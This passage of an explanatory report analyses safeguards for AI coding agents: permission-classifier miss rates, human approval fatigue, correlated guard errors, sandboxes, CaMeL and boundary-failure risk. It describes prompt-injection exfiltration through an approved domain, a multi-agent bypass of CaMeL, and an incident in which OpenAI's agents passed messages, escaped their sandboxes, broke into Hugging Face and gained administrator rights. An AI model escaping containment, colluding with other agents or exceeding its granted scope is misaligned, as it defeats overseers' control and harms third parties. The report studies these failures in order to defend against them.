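| Real actions that exceeded what the user wanted | 52 | 6.6% missed | 17% missed |
| Synthetic attempts to send out private data | 1,000 | 1.8% missed | 5.7% missed |

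The reasoning stage makes auto mode much less disruptive but lets more harmful actions through. If the company's 10 million monthly actions resembled the ordinary ones in the test, the fast filter alone would wrongly block 850,000, while both stages together would wrongly block 40,000. Even with both stages, auto mode would block nearly 50,000 harmless actions for every deletion it prevented. This is a good reason to return blocked actions to the agent instead of sending each one to a person.

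The 17% is about nine misses out of 52 cases, and the 95% binomial interval is 8% to 30%. In the running example, auto mode would therefore leave between 1.0 and 3.6 deletions a year. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample could not include harmful actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

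An agent and a classifier built on similar models may also misread the user in the same way. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer are especially likely to make the same mistakes. This could explain why auto mode missed a larger share of real overreaching actions than of synthetic ones, since the real ones came from a Claude model that had misjudged its task. But the two sets involved different kinds of harm, and 52 cases are too few to establish the cause.

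### What human reviewers catch

In August 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of auto mode with human review. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

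The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's performance did not change with session length.

An 89% success rate means an 11% miss rate, so in the running example auto mode would reduce the expected 12 deletions a year to 1.3. The chance of at least one in a year would still be 1 − e^(−1.3), or 73%. Deletions would happen about nine months apart on average instead of one month. If the company's agents became nine times as active, it would again expect about 12 a year. With human reviewers who performed like the testers, it would expect 10.4 a year.

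Sampling error on the 89% is only about two percentage points either way if the testers saw a wide variety of commands, but Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. The testers had no data of their own at risk, so they may have read the prompts less carefully than engineers working on a live system would. Because the commands were clearly dangerous, the study gives little information about commands that look harmless.

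Tiredness may explain only part of the decline over long sessions. People who approve prompts without reading them get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented among testers who had already seen 50. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for any of these limits to explain easily.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Nearly all commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve almost all of them, which makes the high rate weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they examine some requests closely, although many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety.

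Other research supports the idea of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many prompts stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files, so even an attentive user might have approved it.

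Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who did not. The sample was not representative, but the results suggest that a company can't assume its most careful code reviewers are also careful about approving commands.

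Asking people to review more actions can therefore make review less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a guard that refers 500 actions a day to a person can produce a worse outcome than one that refers five. In the running example, each developer's agents take about 250 state-changing actions per working day, and reviewing each for ten seconds would take about 40 minutes. If the company asked for approval only for the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, each developer would see about two prompts a day. This would work only if the company could identify those actions beforehand, which would have been difficult with the Windows folder links.

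People also switch off safeguards that interrupt them too often. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts, according to Anthropic's August figures. If harmful actions were equally common in those sessions, human reviewers who caught 13.6% of the harmful actions they saw would catch about 10% of all harmful actions.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and judged whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged sessions in auto mode.

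Users chose their own mode, however, and may have preferred manual approval for riskier tasks. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged 1% of manual sessions but 3% of auto mode sessions (both invented figures), flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm would make up 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, which would reverse the ranking.

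### Why an independent test found an 81% miss rate

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting outdated files. Each request has a clear purpose, but its wording may not specify exactly what the agent is allowed to change, and the test environment contains similar items that the agent must not touch.

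The agent attempted 253 changes, of which 142 affected something outside the permitted scope. Auto mode let through 115 of those 142, or 81% (95% interval 74% to 87%). It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted changes. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, so auto mode made little difference on these tasks.

The miss rate is high partly because the classifier never reviewed some of the actions. Of the 142 forbidden changes, 51 were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review because developers can usually inspect and reverse them later. In AmPermBench, however, those files controlled the simulated jobs and stored objects, so an edit could have the same effect as a deletion. The classifier reviewed the other 91 and missed 64 of them, or 70%. With c = 91/142 and m = 64/91, the coverage formula gives the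 overall miss rate of 81%.

The remaining 70% is far above the 17% in Anthropic's March test, mainly because the two tests used different kinds of harmful action. The dangerous commands in the August study were recognisable from their text. In AmPermBench, a forbidden deletion might differ from a permitted one only in who owned the file. For this reason, Ji and colleagues say their result should not be compared directly with the 17%.

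Later research found that the classifier was often not given the rule it was supposed to enforce. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 forbidden actions, OpenAI's Codex missed 78 of 84, and Qwen Code missed 28 of 35. Of these 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the agent's tool output. For example, one request to delete old files did not specify whose, but the benchmark's answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own.

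Yang, Zhou and colleagues then stated the permitted scope in each request and had the classifiers judge the same actions again. Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and the share of permitted actions it wrongly blocked fell from 42% to 2%. Using a stronger model without stating the scope did not reliably help. For Codex and Qwen Code, misses rose slightly.

Clearer instructions also improved the agents' own behaviour. Of the original 384 runs of these tasks, 91 ended with a forbidden change. When the agents repeated the tasks with the scope stated, none proposed a forbidden action. Stating the rules can therefore reduce both p and m. But these statements came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct, which real instructions often aren't.

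The next table applies the different miss rates to the running example's 12 deletions a year.

| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Harmful actions tested | Miss rate | Deletions a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data theft, March 2026 | 1,000 | 5.7% | 0.7 | 50% |
| Clearly dangerous commands, August 2026 | 1,053 | 11% | 1.3 | 73% |
| Real overreaching actions, March 2026 | 52 | 17% | 2.1 | 87% |
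| Ambiguous tasks, newer version | 24 | 54% | 6.5 | 99.8% |
| Ambiguous tasks, first version | 142 | 81% | 9.7 | Over 99.9% |

None of these tests measured the exact outcome in the example. To choose among the figures, the company would need to know whether its deletions usually come from commands that look dangerous or from routine commands with the wrong target. The folder links suggest that at least some would come from routine commands.

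### Adding a second guard

If two guards each miss 10% of harmful actions, it is tempting to multiply the rates and conclude that only 1% will get past both. The general rule is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the guards' errors are independent. If both guards miss the same failures, it is 100%, and the second guard catches nothing that the first missed.

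| Second guard's miss rate on actions the first missed | Both miss | Deletions a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent errors) | 1% | 0.12 | 11% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.6 | 45% |
| 100% (same blind spot) | 10% | 1.2 | 70% |

Chenglin Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often AI judges miss the same actions, using 560 agent actions that a guard should have blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of them. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have gotten past both, but 5.2% did. The second judge missed about half of the actions that the first had missed.

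Combining an AI judge with a different kind of guard worked better. A set of 174 rules that searched the text of each action for patterns missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% when combined with one of the judges. This is close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. On a separate collection of actions that the rules had not been designed for, they missed 52.9% by themselves. The study did not include attackers who adapted to the guards.

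Larger panels of AI judges have the same problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much independent information as two. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the test items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items in the whole test would have been less than one.

A second guard's own accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much it will help. Chenglin Yang added cloud-computing rules that reduced the rule set's misses by 20%, but in the combined test, the panels of three AI judges already stopped every additional action those rules caught. A company choosing a second guard should test it on the actions that the first one misses.

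In Anthropic's tester study, the testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 6 of the 116 (5%) that it missed. Using both auto mode and human review would have left 110 misses, a miss rate of 10.4%, compared with 11.0% for auto mode alone. If their errors had been independent, the combined rate would have been 9.5%. In the running example, adding human approval of every action to auto mode would reduce expected deletions only from 1.32 to 1.25 a year.

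### The case for guards and its limits

Guards are most useful where a technical boundary cannot separate harmful actions from legitimate ones. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode blocked inside the company. One agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead. Another tried to stop processes across about 2,000 parts of a computing cluster, which would have interrupted training jobs on hundreds of processors. A third was asked to provide read-only access to billing information and tried to grant full administrative control.

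Engineers sometimes have good reasons to publish files, stop jobs and grant administrative access. Removing those abilities from an agent would prevent the harm but also block the legitimate work. A guard can instead compare each action with what the user requested, which a fixed boundary cannot do. These examples illustrate that kind of judgement, but Anthropic selected them, so they don't indicate how often auto mode succeeds.

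Without an automated guard, a person often approves almost every action, or nobody reviews them at all. OpenAI's similar guard for Codex reviews actions that would cross the boundary of the agent's sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this guard caught 90.3% of synthetic overreaching actions and stopped to ask a person about 200 times less often than manual approval did. After a refusal, the agent found an acceptable way to continue more than half the time, so a wrong refusal often does little harm.

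In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected that AI-based protections against prompt injection are non-deterministic, so the same input can produce different decisions. He preferred a sandbox that restricts file access and network connections by fixed rules. In August he accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation that it resists prompt injection, even though all 720 attack attempts had failed.

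The decisions of Claude Code's classifier can vary from run to run. In the November tests, Yang, Zhou and colleagues submitted the same 24 forbidden actions to it three times without stating the scope, and it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them.

Randomness would matter little if the miss rate were low enough. A guard that randomly missed one harmful action in a million would easily meet the company's target, while the text-matching rules in Chenglin Yang's study were deterministic and still missed 13.4%. The more serious problem is that nobody can list in advance which harmful actions an AI classifier will allow, so its miss rate on familiar commands may be a poor guide to how it will perform in a new situation or against an attack designed to exploit the classifier.

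Trębacz and colleagues do not expect guards like theirs to provide deterministic guarantees. Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and advises users who need a hard guarantee to add a rule that denies the action in every mode.

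## What hard containment guarantees and how it fails

When a rule denies an action in every mode, no model decides whether to allow it. Claude may still write the forbidden command, but conventional software blocks it. A rule that only matches the text of commands is fairly weak, because a script can delete a file without containing the words the rule matches. Hard containment sets the limit at a lower level, in the operating system. Programs must go through the operating system to change or delete a file, so the limit applies to the deletion itself, however the agent wrote the command.

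### What each mechanism removes

An instruction only changes the probabilities of what the model writes, while a boundary takes effect after the model has written a command. To tell them apart, an engineer can ask whether the agent could cause the unwanted outcome if it tried everything it could. By that test, the separate databases that Replit added later are a boundary, but the eleven warnings to its agent were not. A prompt that tells an agent it has no internet access is not a boundary either, even if the prompt's author believes that access is blocked.

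Each mechanism rules out one kind of outcome but not others. In the table, a virtual machine is a simulated computer that has its own operating system and runs on a real computer, called the host.

| Mechanism | What the agent cannot do while it works | What the agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials kept outside the sandbox | Read or copy a password or key | Use any access that other software grants it |
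| File boundary | Change or delete files outside the workspace | Delete everything inside the workspace |
| Network access denied by default | Send data to a destination that is not on the approved list | Send data to any approved destination |
| Read-only access | Change or delete a file | Read the file and, given a network connection, leak it |
| Read and write access without deletion | Delete a file | Overwrite its contents |
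| Virtual machine | Reach the host's files and programs directly | Change any folder that the host shares with it for writing |

The file boundary is the one that would prevent the irreversible deletions in the running example. It has to cover links, such as the Windows links that led an agent into live files. Anthropic warns that software must follow a link before checking whether the destination is allowed. If it checks first, a link inside an approved folder can lead to a file outside that folder.

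### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses different boundaries for three products. In the chat product claude.ai, code runs on Anthropic's servers in a container, an isolated environment for a program and its files. The container lasts for one session, so the agent has no lasting workspace. The agent cannot delete anything on the user's computer because no code runs there, but it also has no access to the user's files.

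Throwing away an environment or restoring an agent to an earlier state doesn't undo the agent's changes to outside systems. Restoring the agent may also not fix the failure. Wang and colleagues had a language model analyse 95 failed agent runs, and judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the first error would have been enough to recover in only 35 of them. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have repeated.

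Claude Code runs on the developer's own computer, where it needs files and tools to be useful. Anthropic first relied on permission prompts, then added a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which reduced the prompts by 84%. In the sandbox, the agent can read files outside the workspace but write only within it, and has no network access by default. Secrets elsewhere on the computer are therefore protected mainly by the network restriction, which keeps the agent from sending them out.

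A program outside Claude Code's sandbox controls whether each command runs inside the sandbox. A persuasive hidden instruction or a tired user's approval can cause that program to run a command outside it, so part of the protection still depends on a fallible check on each command.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, who may be unable to judge whether a shell command is safe, so Anthropic put it in a virtual machine. The agent's code can access only a settings folder and the folder the user selects. The user can share the selected folder as read-only, read-write, or read-write without deletion. Passwords stay on the host. In the original version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside it could grant an exception.

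That version became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the part that runs the model outside the virtual machine and kept code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still controls what the code can reach.

A boundary also has to be in place before anything dangerous can run. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that let a downloaded project run code in Claude Code before the user had agreed to trust its folder. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code ignore a project's settings until the user agrees to trust the folder.

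The company in the running example would probably choose something like Claude Code's sandbox, because its developers need their own tools. The sandbox would block writes outside each workspace, so an agent could still destroy a day of its developer's work, but not the data the company is most worried about.

### Separating untrusted text from the power to act

The boundaries described so far limit what an agent can reach but not who controls it. An agent that can read messages and send them may still follow a hidden instruction in one of them. CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2025, prevents text of this kind from choosing the agent's actions. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give an example in which a user wants to send Bob the time of a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in the team's messages:

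1. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that will read the messages, find the address and send the text.
2. Conventional software runs the program and calls the tools. The privileged model never sees the messages.
3. To find the address, the program calls a quarantined model, which reads the messages but has no tools.
4. The software stores the address together with labels that record where it came from and who may read it.
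5. Before sending anything, the software checks the labels against a written policy and allows or refuses the call.

A hidden instruction in a message to delete the channel has no effect, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. An attacker could still post a false address for Bob. A policy against sending messages to addresses found in untrusted text would keep messages from going to the false address, but it would also block the user's legitimate request.

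Estimates differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes the reduction in earlier tests as comparatively modest. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, adapted CaMeL's released code to a common set of tests. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the rival. The adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage, but *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also found a large drop in completed tasks when it switched on CaMeL's policy checks. Randori, another design in those tests, was almost as secure without reducing task completion, so the drop may not be inherent to the approach.

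Those tests also show how much of the protection comes from the policies. With the policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one of the models, while every attack failed once the checks were on. By the rule of three, no successes in 629 independent attempts would only show that the success rate is below about 0.5%. CaMeL's structure is stronger evidence for it, because the model that plans the actions never reads the attacker's text.

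That structure can fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. One agent was to fetch the data, the second to summarise it and the third to send the summary. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the data to an outsider. The first two agents treated that instruction as untrusted data, but the third received the summary as part of its own instructions and emailed the data to the outsider.

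In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time when each agent used CaMeL separately. When Peters-Gill and colleagues changed the system so that agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel, no attack succeeded. Agents completed fewer tasks after the change, but the drop was modest with the strongest models.

CaMeL checks each call as it happens, so it can stop a run after some of its effects are already permanent. Nikolaou and colleagues added a check of the whole program before any tool runs. For example, it can reject a plan that would disconnect a computer from the network without first getting approval. The check considers more paths than the program may actually take, so it sometimes rejects a safe plan.

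### The risk when a boundary may be open

All these guarantees hold only if the boundary works. A boundary failure is any state in which it does not, because someone misconfigured it, the software has a flaw, or a permitted path allows more access than it should.

Suppose a boundary has a probability q of opening once during a year, and agents take m actions before somebody closes it. If it otherwise blocks every attempt, the chance that at least one action causes the harm is

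P(harm in a year) = q(1 − (1 − p)^m)

Say q is 1% and the boundary stays open for a month. In the running example, the chance of a deletion in a month is 63%. Multiplying that by q gives a 0.63% chance of a deletion in the year, compared with 99.9994% without a boundary, so the company would meet its target of 1%.

| Time until someone closes the boundary | Chance of a deletion if it opens | Chance of a deletion in a year, with q = 1% |
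|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.2% | 0.03% |
| 1 month | 63% | 0.63% |
| 3 months | 95% | 0.95% |
| 1 year | 99.9994% | 1.0% |

The risk can never exceed q, however many actions the agents take. If the company's agents became ten times as active, a guard that missed 11% of harmful actions would let through about 13 deletions a year instead of 1.3. With the boundary, the chance of any deletion would rise only from 0.63% to 1%.

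The 1% is an assumption. With one shared boundary, the company would need 300 years without an opening to show, by the rule of three, that q is below 1%. If each of its 1,900 developers had a separate sandbox, it would collect 1,900 sandbox-years of evidence every year. At 1%, it should expect about 19 openings a year, each exposing only one developer's share of the actions. The expected number of deletions would still be about 0.01 a year, the same as with one shared boundary. However, a faulty update could open all 1,900 sandboxes at once.

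Closing a boundary quickly can make up for a high q. Even if the boundary were certain to open once a year, the company would still meet its target if someone closed it within about seven hours, the time the agents take to perform 100,000 actions. Every hour, an automatic test could try to delete a dummy file outside a workspace and raise an alarm if it succeeded. The test would need to try links and other indirect routes as well as the direct path.

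### Agents that search for gaps

The formula assumes that a boundary opens for reasons unrelated to the agent. But a capable agent may look for a way through when the boundary stops it from finishing a task. Every action is then another chance to find a gap, so the probability of a boundary failure grows with the number of actions, as the probability of a deletion did.

Let g be the chance that the boundary has a gap the model is able to find, f the chance that a single action finds it if it exists, and n the number of actions in a year. Then

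P(an agent gets through in a year) = g(1 − (1 − f)^n)

Suppose a gap certainly exists and one action in a billion finds it. With 120 million actions a year, the chance that an agent gets through during the year is 11%. To keep that chance below 1%, f would have to be under 8.4 in 100 billion, the same limit the company faced for deletions before it had a boundary. An agent that gets through on purpose will probably then do what it was trying to do, so the small p no longer helps.

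But an agent can only find a gap that exists, so the risk cannot exceed g, the chance that there is a findable gap. Likewise, the risk from accidental openings cannot exceed q. If g is only 5%, the 11% falls to about 0.6%. This is a reason to keep the boundary small and test it heavily.

More capable models raise both g and f because they can find gaps that earlier models could not. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* describes Claude Mythos Preview as the first model to consistently break through the sandbox protections of modern browsers and operating systems. Developers can use the same ability to find gaps before their agents do. In March 2026, Mozilla, which makes Firefox, released fixes for flaws that an earlier Claude model had found. Each fix, once installed, lowers g for every later action.

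In Anthropic's experience, widely used components held while the parts its engineers had built failed, so it recommends relying on isolation software that attackers have been testing for years. This is sensible, but its account dates from May 2026, and software that has withstood human attackers may not withstand models that can search for flaws much faster.

### How three boundaries failed

In one of Anthropic's cases, data left Claude Cowork through an approved domain. The network rules had to allow connections to Anthropic's service because the product can't function without it. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload other files from the workspace to an attacker's account on that service. The boundary allowed the upload because it checked the destination, which was on the approved list.

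The path had been open since the rule took effect, so q in the formula was effectively 100% for this outcome. No part of the containment had to fail, and it would have passed a test that tried to reach a forbidden domain. Anthropic concluded that approving a domain means approving everything an agent can do there. The product now allows only requests that belong to the user's own session.

Repetition matters more when a boundary has never been closed. Anthropic's security exercises were connected to the internet by mistake, and only the models' behaviour protected real companies, so running more exercises made an incident more likely.

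OpenAI's July 2026 incident comes much closer to agents searching for gaps in their containment. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, and most were supposed to be isolated from one another. They could install software packages through an internal service that had a limited internet connection. On 12 May an agent used the service to leave a note for other agents. Two weeks later, another agent used it to reach the internet.

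OpenAI rebuilt the service after heavy agent traffic caused an outage on 4 July. By 8 July, agents had found new ways to communicate and get online. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face, then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, after a security alert. By then, 54 days had passed since an agent first reached the internet.

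In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and getting online, but the leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant this was. For m, the company should therefore keep counting actions after someone first notices a problem, until someone closes the boundary.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the message board. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. The number of stuck, persistent agents would therefore be a better measure of exposure than the total number of actions.

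Agents also raised f by sharing what they found, which made one agent's discovery available to hundreds. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that another model used access left behind by earlier agents to give itself administrator rights. Training may have raised f as well. OpenAI found that agents probed their surroundings increasingly often during one training run, and that the training reinforced this behaviour.

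The agents had combined several previously unknown flaws, but someone could still have questioned the permitted path beforehand. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents didn't need the service that gave them a route out. If OpenAI had installed packages in advance, that route would not have existed, but the agents would have been limited to those packages.

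OpenAI is now building more isolated sandboxes, and says it has designed its network controls so that one compromised service no longer gives access to the internet. It has also extended its guards, which had not covered these evaluations. In later tests, the public ChatGPT product's instructions and surrounding software reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of the models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Guards like these can therefore protect a boundary by reducing how often agents try to cross it and how long it stays open.

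The incident applies only partly to the running example. OpenAI's agents were trying to break into software, with reduced safeguards and often with impossible tasks. The agents in the running example are mostly writing code, and one that mistakes a link for a folder isn't trying to escape. The file boundary should stop that mistake however often it occurs. But some coding tasks are also impossible, and Claude models have escaped sandboxes just to finish their work, so the company has to allow for both mistakes and escape attempts.

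### What isolation costs

Isolation makes an agent less useful and harder to monitor. Companies considering Claude Cowork asked why their security software could not monitor activity inside it. The isolation that contains the agent's code also blocks that software. Administrators can collect logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Poor visibility can increase m because people take longer to notice that a boundary has failed.

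Sometimes an agent is more secure because it can do less. A 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, which Willison highlighted, describes agent designs that resist prompt injection by deliberately preventing the agent from solving arbitrary tasks. A company that wants an assistant for one well-defined job loses little from this, but one that wants a general coding agent may lose most of the benefit.

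A boundary can depend only on facts its software can check, so it cannot always prevent a harmful outcome without also blocking legitimate work. Suppose the company asks its agents to delete customer records that are no longer needed. An agent with permission to delete those records can also delete one that someone still needs, because a file boundary cannot distinguish the two deletions.

Sometimes engineers can find another fact to check. In the approved-domain case, that fact was whose session a request belonged to. If the customer records have an expiry date, a program can refuse to delete any that have not expired. The company can also change the work, for example by letting agents only mark records for deletion and having a separate program delete them 30 days later. The agents could still mark the wrong record, but somebody would have 30 days to notice the mistake.

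In other cases, the task itself requires the dangerous ability. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a test in which the user asked an agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With CaMeL's policies switched off, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out any instructions in the file, including an attacker's. Policies can still forbid particular actions, but they can stop the file from controlling the agent only by refusing the request. A similar case, in which a document specifies what the agent should pay, remained difficult for four separately developed defences.

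### What machine-checked proofs can add

Testing can try only some of the ways an agent might get through a boundary. A machine-checked proof shows that software meets a written specification for every input the proof covers, and a separate program checks each step of the proof. For those inputs, an agent that makes a billion attempts is no more likely to find a violation of the specification than an agent that makes one. In the formula for agents that search, g is therefore zero for gaps where the software violates its specification on a covered input.

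Until recently such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project also uncovered bugs that had gone undetected for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that each of 239 test programs finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They apply to inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

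Most desktop computers and servers use a different kind of processor, x86, which is harder to model. A week later, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reported a proof covering the whole behaviour of a Linux program on x86. The proof applies to the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust that the compiler, which translates source code into machine code, is free of errors.

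Memory errors are a common way to break out of a sandbox, so proofs like these could close many gaps. The proofs do not yet cover the complete sandboxes that agents run in. According to *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, even the verified operating-system kernel seL4 has a multicore version that remains unverified.

A proof also guarantees only what its specification states. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that AI has made proofs easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. Suppose Anthropic had proved that Cowork's network filter allowed connections only to approved domains. The proof would have been correct, but the attacker would still have received the files. The specification needed to require that no data from the workspace could reach another person's account.

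The same problem would have arisen at OpenAI. METR notes that the package service was not designed to keep its users' activity separate, and that agents could exchange messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages. A proof that the service worked as designed might have ruled out some of the flaws that agents later used to get online, but it would not have stopped them from using the service as a message board.

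A useful specification for the company would be that an agent cannot change or delete any file outside its workspace, whatever links or programs it uses. If engineers proved that the file boundary enforces this, the company could stop worrying about unusual paths and strangely worded commands. It would still have to check that each developer's computer was running the verified version, with the boundary switched on and the right folder selected.

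## Deciding which outcomes must be made impossible

Even a boundary that works perfectly costs money and blocks some useful work, so the company has to decide which harms justify one.

### Comparing the loss with the cost

The simplest rule uses expected loss. A boundary is worth having if the loss it avoids is greater than the cost of running it plus the value of the work it prevents:

(D₀ − D₁) × L > B + W

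D₀ is the expected number of incidents a year without the boundary, and D₁ is the number with it. L is the average loss per incident, B is the yearly cost of the boundary, and W is the yearly value of the lost work.

Suppose an irreversible deletion costs the company $2 million on average. With 12 deletions a year and no boundary, the company expects to lose $24 million a year. If a boundary has a 1% chance each year of opening for a month, the company can expect 0.01 deletions a year, at an expected cost of $20,000. Suppose also that the boundary costs $1 million a year to maintain and test, and that each of the 1,900 developers loses an hour a month to it, with each hour worth $100. The total cost is then about $3.3 million a year, so the company should clearly build the boundary. It would be worth building even if each developer lost ten hours a month.

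The answer changes if the company already has a guard. With a miss rate of 11%, auto mode would leave $2.6 million of expected losses a year, which is less than the cost of the boundary. With the 17% miss rate from Anthropic's March test, it would leave $4.1 million, which is more. The two options break even at a miss rate of about 14%, which is well within the March test's margin of error, so the company can't tell from the test which option is cheaper.

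*CASEL* (2026) applies similar reasoning to single actions. For each proposed action, it looks for the response with the lowest combined cost of remaining expected harm, computing and interrupting the user. An average action in the running example has a one in 10 million chance of costing $2 million, so its expected loss is 20 cents. Ten seconds of a developer's time costs 28 cents, so reviewing every action for that long would cost more than it saved even if the developer caught every mistake. If all the risk comes from the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, each of those has an expected loss of $25. Reviewing those for ten seconds each would be worthwhile even if developers caught only 13.6% of harmful actions, as the testers in Anthropic's study did.

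### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a failure rate, but a company that has had no incidents has only an upper bound. After one clean year, the company's expected loss could be anywhere from nothing to $6 million a year, and the boundary's cost of $3.3 million falls within that range. The upper bound on the expected loss drops below the boundary's cost only after a clean record of

3L / (B + W) years

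This is 22 months for a $2 million loss and 183 years for a $200 million loss. A company can therefore sometimes use its record to show that a boundary against moderate losses isn't worth the money, but it can't do this for very large losses. Even 22 months is a long time when developers replace their models several times a year.

The average loss, L, can be just as uncertain. If a few huge losses make up most of the long-run total, the average of the losses seen so far will usually be too low.

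The expected number of incidents is also meaningless if an attacker can choose how often to try. Martin Alderson, who writes about software, points out that nobody would call a well-known type of database flaw fixed if the fix worked only 99.99% of the time. An attacker who made 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

The rule also gives the wrong answer when someone else bears the loss. If the company paid only 10% of the cost of each deletion and its customers paid the rest, its own expected loss would be $2.4 million a year. It would save money by not building the boundary, even though the total expected loss would still be $24 million. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package, the 15 systems that installed it belonged to people who had no part in Anthropic's tests. L has to include everyone's losses for the decision to be fair. Even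 then, some people may bear a risk they never agreed to and receive none of the benefit.

### Losses that cannot be averaged out

Expected loss works well for a company that can survive each loss, because profits in good years offset losses in bad ones, but it works much less well when a single loss can end the company.

In a hypothetical game, a player bets everything in every round. Each round has a 99.9% chance of increasing the player's money by 1% and a 0.1% chance of wiping it out, in which case the player has to stop. The average return is about 0.9% a round. After 1,000 rounds, the average amount of money per player is about 7,700 times the starting amount, but 63% of players have nothing. After 5,000 rounds, the average is even higher, but more than 99% of players have nothing.

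If the bad outcome took only 10% of the player's money, almost every player would be more than 10,000 times richer after 1,000 rounds. Players would lose just as often, but they could recover in later rounds, which is impossible after losing everything.

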